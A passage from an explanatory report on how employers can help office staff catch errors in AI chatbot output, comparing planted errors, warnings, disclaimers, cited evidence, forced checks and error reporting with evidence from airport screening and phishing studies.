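Each error then needs a difficulty rating, like the ones the NIST Phish Scale gives phishing emails. The employer could show the error to a few colleagues outside the department and count how many catch it. The rating should also record how a worker could catch the error. Liu and colleagues designed their tasks around three ways of judging a chatbot's answer: general knowledge, a document the worker already has, and an online search. A clerk may be good at one of these methods and poor at another. AI reviewers are uneven too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*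 (2026), one system caught about half of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the planted citation errors.

Planted errors should arrive at irregular intervals. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) planned to show fake images on a US airport scanner this way. They cite earlier research in which people remembered skills longer when they spread out their practice, and they expected an unpredictable schedule to work better than a fixed one.

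Planted errors can give feedback to everyone who makes a decision, which is their main advantage over phishing simulations. Embedded phishing training reached only the staff who failed, a median of 10% per simulation at UC San Diego Health. With a planted error, a clerk who doesn't notice the wrong deadline sees the right one and its source, and a clerk who catches it learns that her check was worth making. The feedback should be short enough to read in a few seconds.

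When she flags an output with no planted error, the message should state that none was planted but that the chatbot may still have made a mistake of its own. It should also ask her to finish the check.

Finally, the employer has to remove every planted error before it can do harm:

1. The software saves the original output and logs the change.
2. It blocks sending, copying and exporting until the clerk accepts or flags the output.
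3. It then restores the original and tells her exactly what was wrong, in case she has remembered the false date.
4. She checks the restored version as she would any other output.
5. At the end of the day, someone compares the log with the files and messages that left the department.

Planted errors belong in a queue where staff approve drafts, because they are easy to block there. Blocking them is hard in an open chat window, where a clerk can read out a wrong date over the phone before she has clicked anything.

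### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

*Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals the fake, and she inspects the bag again without it. If she misses it, she gets a message saying that she missed it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, covering 728 screeners and 1.2 million fake images. The system aimed to add a fake to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more fakes also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of fakes caught went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing. Planted threats can therefore measure a skill that matters in real work. But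 screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the fakes, so a clerk who finds 80% of planted errors will probably find fewer than 80% of the real ones.

The airport had no comparison group working without fake images, so these figures can't show whether the fakes improved anyone's performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not. It also notes that performance data from the US system are classified, which makes the benefit hard to judge from outside.

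Easy fakes produce high scores that are a poor measure of individual ability. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared each screener's results on odd and even dates. With a standard set of images, nearly everyone did well, and the correlation was only 0.33 even after seven months. With a harder set at another type of checkpoint, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The harder set also used complete images of bags, which made difficulty more consistent, so the higher correlations may not be due to difficulty alone.

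Scores rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The researchers advise replacing easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. They also cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the fake images unrealistic. Planted AI errors could have similar giveaways, such as a slight delay before the altered summary appears.

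Hofer and Schwaninger's harder set also included harmless bags, which let them count false alarms. An office could do the same by including, along with the planted errors, outputs that someone has already confirmed are correct.

Collecting scores also achieves little if nobody uses them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some airports had not sent their results to the national database as required, which limited the use of those results in improving training.

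### Learning to catch one kind of error

Becker and colleagues tested directly whether planted targets help people find other rare targets. Students searched screens of letters for a T or an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers then added 50 trials with planted targets to every 150 ordinary ones. In one experiment with 81 students, the share of ordinary targets found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms.

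But the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, students found more of the other Ts but no more of the Os. A clerk who practises only on wrong dates may likewise get better at spotting wrong dates but not missing exceptions. Letters are much simpler than policy summaries, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether practising on varied examples from a broad category would help people find other examples in it. Until someone tests that with AI errors, the safest course is to plant every kind of error that matters.

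The benefit seems to come mainly from making targets appear more common. Planted targets helped even without feedback, although students who got feedback did better overall. If the same is true at work, the effect may disappear soon after the employer stops planting errors. A quarter of the trials in these experiments had planted targets, compared with the airport's 2.9%.

Two small experiments with an automated assistant suggest that practice on failures has similarly narrow effects. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a system that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Those who experienced rare failures of the system during training later checked its recommendations significantly more thoroughly, though still not always enough.

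The training's effect on how often people followed wrong advice is much less clear. People who checked least were more likely to follow a false recommendation, so more checking ought to help, but this difference between people doesn't establish that the training prevented any of these errors. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

In a companion experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some trainees experience alarms that failed to sound and only told others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the failures relied less on the alarm and missed fewer faults when it stayed silent. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully and followed wrong ones just as often. This experiment also had only 24 participants, but the result fits the one with letters, where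 people also learned to guard against the kind of failure they had experienced.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, goes further and concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training could still partly improve checking. But the conclusion is a reason to measure whether fewer wrong outputs get through, and not only how often staff open the source document, because they might open it more often without catching more errors.

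### Tests with AI output

No published trial appears to have planted errors in the AI output that office staff use in their everyday work, given the staff feedback, and measured whether they caught more real errors afterwards. Several similar studies used planted errors to test people rather than train them.

The nearest workplace study is a field experiment by Accenture and MIT with 140 Accenture research staff, described in Fortune (2024). The researchers highlighted parts of AI-generated text to make people think more carefully about it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, they also planted some errors without highlighting them, to find out when the highlighting helped. The researchers did not plant these errors as practice for later work.

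Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade and were told that either a colleague or an AI system had given it. They responded differently depending on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient. A payroll exercise should therefore include both overpayments and underpayments.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* provides even less evidence about training. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The exercise shows how the chatbot influenced their answers, but not whether the teaching made them less susceptible to it, because all of the students had attended the lecture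 and there was no later test. Recording people's answers before they consult a chatbot is still useful, because it identifies those who were right until they saw its advice.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial that would provide some of the missing evidence. At least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI that gave a planted wrong answer once or twice and then disclosed the error. A possible fourth group would get the wrong answers without feedback, which would separate the effect of the feedback from that of the errors. The test would take an hour, so it couldn't show whether any benefit lasted.

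### How many errors to plant

Hunter and colleagues suggest, as an example, planting an error in one of every thousand emails that an AI system drafts for doctors. At that rate, a clerk who sees 200 outputs a week would see a planted error about every five weeks. That might work as an occasional reminder, but it would take almost ten years to collect 100 results from that clerk.

To measure how well she checks, the employer needs many more. If she catches a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

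±1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ]

The table assumes that she catches half of them and sees 800 outputs in four weeks. It also assumes that each planted error takes her six minutes, five to look up the fact and one to read the feedback. Six minutes is slightly too high, since she may look nothing up when she misses one.

| Planted per week | Share of outputs | Total in four weeks | Margin of error | Her time in four weeks |
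|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 8 | ±35 points | 48 min |
| 6 | 3% | 24 | ±20 points | 2 h 24 min |
| 10 | 5% | 40 | ±15 points | 4 h |
| 25 | 12.5% | 100 | ±10 points | 10 h |

If errors are planted in about 3% of outputs, roughly the airport's rate, a measured catch rate of 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. A usable individual score takes about 100 planted errors, or one in every eight outputs for a month. Using a different method, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake images per screener gave a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images, if the score has consequences for the individual.

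Clerks may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, and larger differences are easier to detect. If clerks' true catch rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, 24 planted errors per clerk would be enough for a reliability of 0.7. The employer could then tell roughly who needed help, but each clerk's score would still have a margin of error of 20 points.

One error in every eight answers is too many for ordinary work. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are naturally wrong, the clerk would meet about seven times as many errors as usual. She would probably become much more watchful, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common, and her score would then not reflect how well she normally catches errors. It is better to plant six errors a week and wait about four months for an individual score. A department of twenty clerks would still have 480 results every month, enough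 to estimate its average to within about five points.

Even six planted errors a week can take up extra time by making the clerk doubt right answers. If she flagged 15% of right answers instead of 10%, she would look up 38 more of them in four weeks, which would take another 3 hours and 10 minutes. The chatbot would make about 16 real errors in those four weeks. If practice raised her catch rate from 50% to 60%, she would catch 1.6 more of them, and each extra catch would take about three and a half hours. That may be worthwhile for tax rates or contract deadlines, but hardly for routine replies to colleagues. Someone also has to prepare the planted errors. At ten minutes each, 24 errors take four hours, though several clerks could share the same set.

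### Objections to planting errors

Staff may object that their employer is deceiving them. This objection is stronger for planted errors than for phishing simulations, because a simulation imitates an outside criminal, while a planted error corrupts a tool that the employer has told staff to use. The employer can partly answer the objection by explaining the programme in advance and keeping only the timing secret, as UC San Diego Health did with its simulations. The explanation may also make staff more careful, which is what the employer wants.

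The exercise also creates a record of each worker's mistakes. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and the European Union requires extra training for those who fall below a threshold. An office could show individual results only to the worker and give managers the department's average. Showing managers individual results would be unfair in the first few months anyway, because 24 results are too few to justify disciplining anyone.

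Hunter and colleagues worry that people who expect a trick at any moment may become anxious, reject good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend talking to staff after each exercise to explain its purpose and make clear that the AI is often right. This may not be enough, so if false alarms rise but the catch rate doesn't, the employer should plant fewer errors or stop planting them.

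The exercise could also give staff a false sense of security, as some phishing training pages may have done. The feedback should therefore include real mistakes that reached a customer or colleague, so that staff know the software stops only planted errors.

The most serious objection is that a planted error could escape into real work. Holding back outputs lowers the risk, but a program that alters documents can fail. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend the exercise when a message is urgent and, where a mistake could be catastrophic, would run it only in a separate training environment. The same rule suits a payroll office on the day it pays salaries. The clerk can practise on copies of last month's summaries instead, although she will then know she is being tested.

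## Warnings, reporting and required checks during the work

Courses and planted errors try to change what staff do later, on their own. An employer can also help at the moment of decision, by warning staff about a doubtful item, showing them its source or requiring a check before they continue. In the phishing trial where a training page left staff slightly worse off, warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds.

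### Warnings on suspicious emails

For that trial, the company divided 14,733 employees into twelve groups of 1,223 to 1,231 people. Four groups saw a short warning above each simulated phishing email, four saw a detailed one and four saw none. The short warning told readers to be careful because the email looked suspicious. The detailed one also gave reasons, such as a link that didn't lead to the address it displayed. Each condition covered about 4,900 people and 39,000 emails, so the counts that Lain and colleagues report are directly comparable.

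| | No warning | Short warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,964 | 1,427 | 1,289 |
| Click rate | 10.1% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Dangerous actions | 2,994 | 998 | 893 |
| Rate of dangerous actions | 7.6% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The short warning lowered the click rate by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for the training at UC San Diego Health. The detailed warning was not significantly better than the short one. These results fit the idea that staff clicked mainly because they weren't paying attention, since the short warning taught them nothing about phishing.

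However, the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so they were never wrong. A real filter would also put warnings on some genuine messages, and staff who kept finding these messages harmless would start to ignore the warnings. Lain and colleagues add that some employees may have learned to associate the warning with an exercise. They call for tests that also put warnings on genuine but suspicious-looking emails. Until someone runs such a test, the two-thirds reduction is probably close to the most a warning can achieve.

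### A label on every answer

Chatbots often carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it can't help a payroll clerk decide which answers to check, because it appears on all of them. The value of a warning depends on how much more often it appears on wrong answers than on right ones:

odds that a warned answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers with a warning / share of right answers with a warning)

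If 5% of answers are wrong, the odds that any one answer is wrong are 5 to 95. Labelling every answer leaves those odds unchanged, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to carry the label. In the phishing trial, only fake emails carried the added warnings, so an email with one was certain to be fake.

A realistic warning would fall somewhere in between. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. It judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often those judgments agreed. The system judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 with the lowest confidence. Those 280 sentences, 15% of the total, accounted for nearly half of its mistakes. Someone who checked only the system's verdicts on those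 sentences would find a mistake in about two out of five, compared with one in eight if she chose verdicts at random.

The other half of the mistakes would carry no warning, and she might trust those verdicts more as a result. A model's confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy on some tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

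### Tests of disclaimers and highlighting

A warning label that appears everywhere may do little as a reminder that AI can be wrong. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three fictional patients, then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, and those who saw no warning changed 15.3%.

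The title claims more than the evidence supports. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. The researchers also deliberately made every case ambiguous, with signs of both conditions, so the trial measured whether students took advice and can't show whether a warning helps people catch an error. The students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight people usually give advice in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to make them more sceptical.

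Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions that had right answers. They asked 400 people to solve two logic problems from a law school entrance test and estimate how many beans or sweets were in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had selected good and bad advice in roughly equal amounts. One group got the advice unchanged, and the others got one of three versions:

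- a disclaimer at the end, beginning "Remember to verify this information"
- coloured highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument or calculation that left the reader to work out the answer it supported

All three made people follow bad advice less often on at least one task, but mostly by making them follow less advice overall. Only the disclaimer made people significantly better at telling when to follow the advice, and only on the logic problems. Highlighting had the least effect and gave people a worse opinion of the advice. People may also misread it easily, because it marks improbable words and a wrong deadline can be a probable phrase.

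The disclaimer's success is hard to apply to an office. Each participant saw it four times, while a clerk might see it 200 times a week, and Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore a warning that never changes. The researchers had also chosen questions that were hard to look up, so the disclaimer could only make people think again, whereas in an office it would have to make them open a document. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined.

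Disclaimers are popular partly because they cost almost nothing. Employers may also hope that a disclaimer protects them legally, but Blanchard and colleagues think that protection is limited. They describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misled a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Evidence beside the answer

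Telling staff to check does little if checking is slow. A citation makes checking faster because the reader doesn't have to find the source. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Explanations without sources could increase that reliance, perhaps because they made an answer feel complete.

People rarely open the sources, though. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in earlier studies did so only 10% to 28% of the time. In one of those studies, the researchers had made sure that the sources were reliable, so people may have trusted a familiar name without reading further. The sources an office chatbot cites may be unreliable or may not exist, as with the invented cases that lawyers filed.

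Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict and two supporting documents that they could open with a click in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

These results are encouraging, but every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved their decisions. Judging the AI was also their only task, and they had up to five minutes for each claim. Some people seemed to rely on a written explanation instead of reading all the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all of them, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

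Jain and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge the accuracy of AI-written sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people who saw its search results and quoted evidence but not its verdict did better than people without help when the verdict was right (79.3% correct against 71.3%). When the verdict was wrong, the two groups did about equally well (64.0% against 61.5%).

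Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help. Evidence seems to help most when people draw their own conclusions from it.

The software could show the payroll clerk the deadline from the summary next to the policy sentence it came from, so she could compare the two in seconds. This would catch a misread date, but not every error. If the software had found last year's policy, the summary and the policy sentence would agree and both be wrong. If the summary had left out an exception, nothing in it would prompt her to check for one. She would still need to know which policy is current and sometimes read the whole section.

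### Two answers, or several smaller questions

A chatbot normally gives one answer, which may make alternatives harder to think of. Xu and colleagues instead showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low. People were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two answers, compared with 37.7% for the model alone.

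The improvement came mostly from questions the model had got right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those questions, or about eight questions. It rose by 5.3 points, or about four questions, where the model had been wrong, and this increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.213). Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. Showing people two answers therefore helped them use the model's correct answers, but there is little sign that it helped them catch its mistakes.

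Xu and colleagues also had the model break each question into an average of about nine parts and answer them. People worked on the parts where the model was least confident, and the model combined everything into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search. It fell by 41.7 points on one set of graduate-level science questions and did not change on tests of deception. These figures are very imprecise because there were only about 15 questions of each type on average.

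The failure on deception shows how dividing a task into parts can leave out the problem people need to catch. When people had to judge whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model split up the gardening advice but included no part about the system's behaviour. Similarly, if software divided a contract into price, delivery and notice period, a purchasing assistant might check all three carefully without considering whether the contract contained an unusual penalty. Someone who knows the work should write the list of parts and include a check for anything missing.

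### Making a check harder to skip

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several measures of this kind, which they called *cognitive forcing*, on people making decisions about nutrition with an AI system's suggestions. The measures reduced overreliance, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues note in *Is That Clear?* (2026) that people tend to rate such aids less favourably.

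Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough to make people use that advice well. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, including the group that received the advice unchanged. On the logic problems, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Some followed bad advice, and others stuck to their own wrong answer.

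The clerk also cannot write her own summary before reading the chatbot's, since the chatbot is meant to save her that work. But she could look up one important fact first. If the software required her to enter the deadline from the policy before it showed the summary, she would have to open the policy, and the software could compare her date with the one in the summary. Ticking a box marked "I have checked this" would take less time, but she could do it without looking at the policy.

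The time spent checking depends on how many outputs need a check and how long each check takes. Suppose she handles 200 outputs a week. If she needs two minutes to find the relevant passage herself, checking one fact in each output would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the passage appeared beside the answer and she needed only 15 seconds, it would take 50 minutes. Checking only the 40 outputs that contain a payment or a deadline would then take ten minutes. An employer is much more likely to get staff to do ten minutes of checking a week than most of a day.

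Users can prefer an assistant that makes them less careful. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, and deliberately made two of every three answers violate a stated requirement. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. They felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%.

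They also accepted more of the sound answers (76% against 61%), so the questions seem to have made them less suspicious in general without making them worse at telling good answers from bad. Some of that increase is reasonable, because the answers now suited their preferences. But people accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the fault concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. An employer that surveyed its staff would probably have concluded that the questions were an improvement.

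### One employee's report can protect the rest

The measures so far help one person at a time, but phishing defences also use staff as a group. At many companies, employees can press a button to report a suspicious email. If the security team confirms that the email is phishing, it can delete copies from other inboxes and block new ones. The company then needs only one employee to report the email before anyone else clicks.

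Lain and colleagues studied a button for reporting suspicious emails that about 21,000 employees had at the company in their earlier trial. Staff kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months. Their reports were correct 68% of the time, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. Trial participants who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the simulated emails, compared with 7.6% for branch workers who mainly used one specialised program.

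About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that a campaign reaching 100 employees would draw between 8 and 25 reports, very probably including one within five minutes. That is somewhat optimistic, because if each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of at least one is 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25. The chance of at least one within half an hour is at least 94% in either case.

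In the last five months, staff also sent 918 reports of real phishing emails, from which the researchers identified 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Software sorted the reports first, so people had to decide on only 689 of the 7,191 reports about real emails, or about one and a half a day. Employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. But the comparison group included some people who had only reported harmless emails, which probably exaggerates the effect.

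Rozema and Davis measured whether the first report of a lure arrived before the first click. The paper's summary reports that this happened in 36% to 55% of cases, but its detailed results give 52.9% of 17 lures, with a range of 28.6% to 75% between the training groups. Training made no significant difference, though with so few lures the study was unlikely to detect one. When a report did come first, it typically came about half an hour before the first click. A security team that reads its reports once a day would be too slow to use that half hour, so the researchers suggest an automatic response.

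### When reporting an AI error helps others

Reporting works for phishing because many people get the same email. Some AI errors also reach many people. If the office chatbot is still using last year's vacation policy, it will give the old deadline to everyone who asks. One report lets the employer replace the outdated policy and tell the people who already got the wrong date.

Suppose *n* people see the same error and each independently has a chance *r* of noticing and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is

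1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* is only 5%, the chance of at least one report is 5% when one person sees the error, 40% when ten do and over 99% when a hundred do. If those hundred people ask one after another and the employer fixes the fault immediately after the first report, about 20 see the wrong date on average and 80 do not. A workforce can therefore be likely to detect an error that many people see, even if each person rarely catches errors. These figures assume that people's chances are independent, which they are not. An error with nothing odd about it may get past everyone, and a delay in fixing a reported error would reduce the number of people protected.

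A one-off error, such as the chatbot swapping two digits in a single employee's payslip summary, leaves no copies to remove. The clerk who notices it protects that employee, but reporting it doesn't directly protect anyone else. Most errors in contract summaries are probably like this, because each summary is of a different document.

Reports of one-off errors can still be useful when combined. If staff filed ten separate reports of wrong notice periods, the employer would know to require a check of notice periods. But staff can report only the errors they notice.

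Nobody appears to have tested a reporting button for AI errors on a scale comparable to the phishing trial, so it is uncertain whether staff would use one. They have less reason to report an AI error than a phishing email, because correcting the error solves their own problem, and some may not want to admit how much they use the chatbot. Sorting the reports would also be harder. Security software can follow a suspicious link to see where it leads, but someone may have to read a contract to confirm that a chatbot's summary misstates it. A chatbot also words the same mistake differently for different people, which makes other instances harder to find. To search for them, the employer would need to keep a record of questions and answers.

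An employer could adapt Rozema and Davis's measure to test such a system by recording how often the first report of a shared error arrived before anyone used the wrong answer in a letter or payment.

### What staff still need to learn

These aids reduce how much staff have to remember, but staff still need some instruction to use them. The clerk has to know that highlighting marks words the model gave a low probability, and that an answer without highlighting may still be wrong. She also has to judge whether a quoted passage supports the answer. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants trusted evidence more when it contained statistics, even though they didn't know where it came from. A short lesson with examples from her own work could cover this, including how to tell a current policy from an old one and what to do when the summary doesn't match the source.

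Reporting needs even less training. The company in Lain and colleagues' trial advertised its reporting button in the internal news, and 29% of the participants used it at least once. To report an AI error, staff would also have to include the question they asked, the answer they got and the source that contradicts the answer. The software could attach the question and answer automatically.

A long general course seems a poor substitute for these instructions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when they received flawed advice. Practice at checking may help more. In Jain and colleagues' study, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, though some of that increase could have come from weaker participants dropping out.

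By the last round, showing people the evidence no longer made them more accurate on the hardest sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. An aid that helps a new clerk may therefore make an experienced one less accurate. An employer can test for this by switching the aid off for a random share of outputs every few months and comparing how many errors staff catch with and without it.
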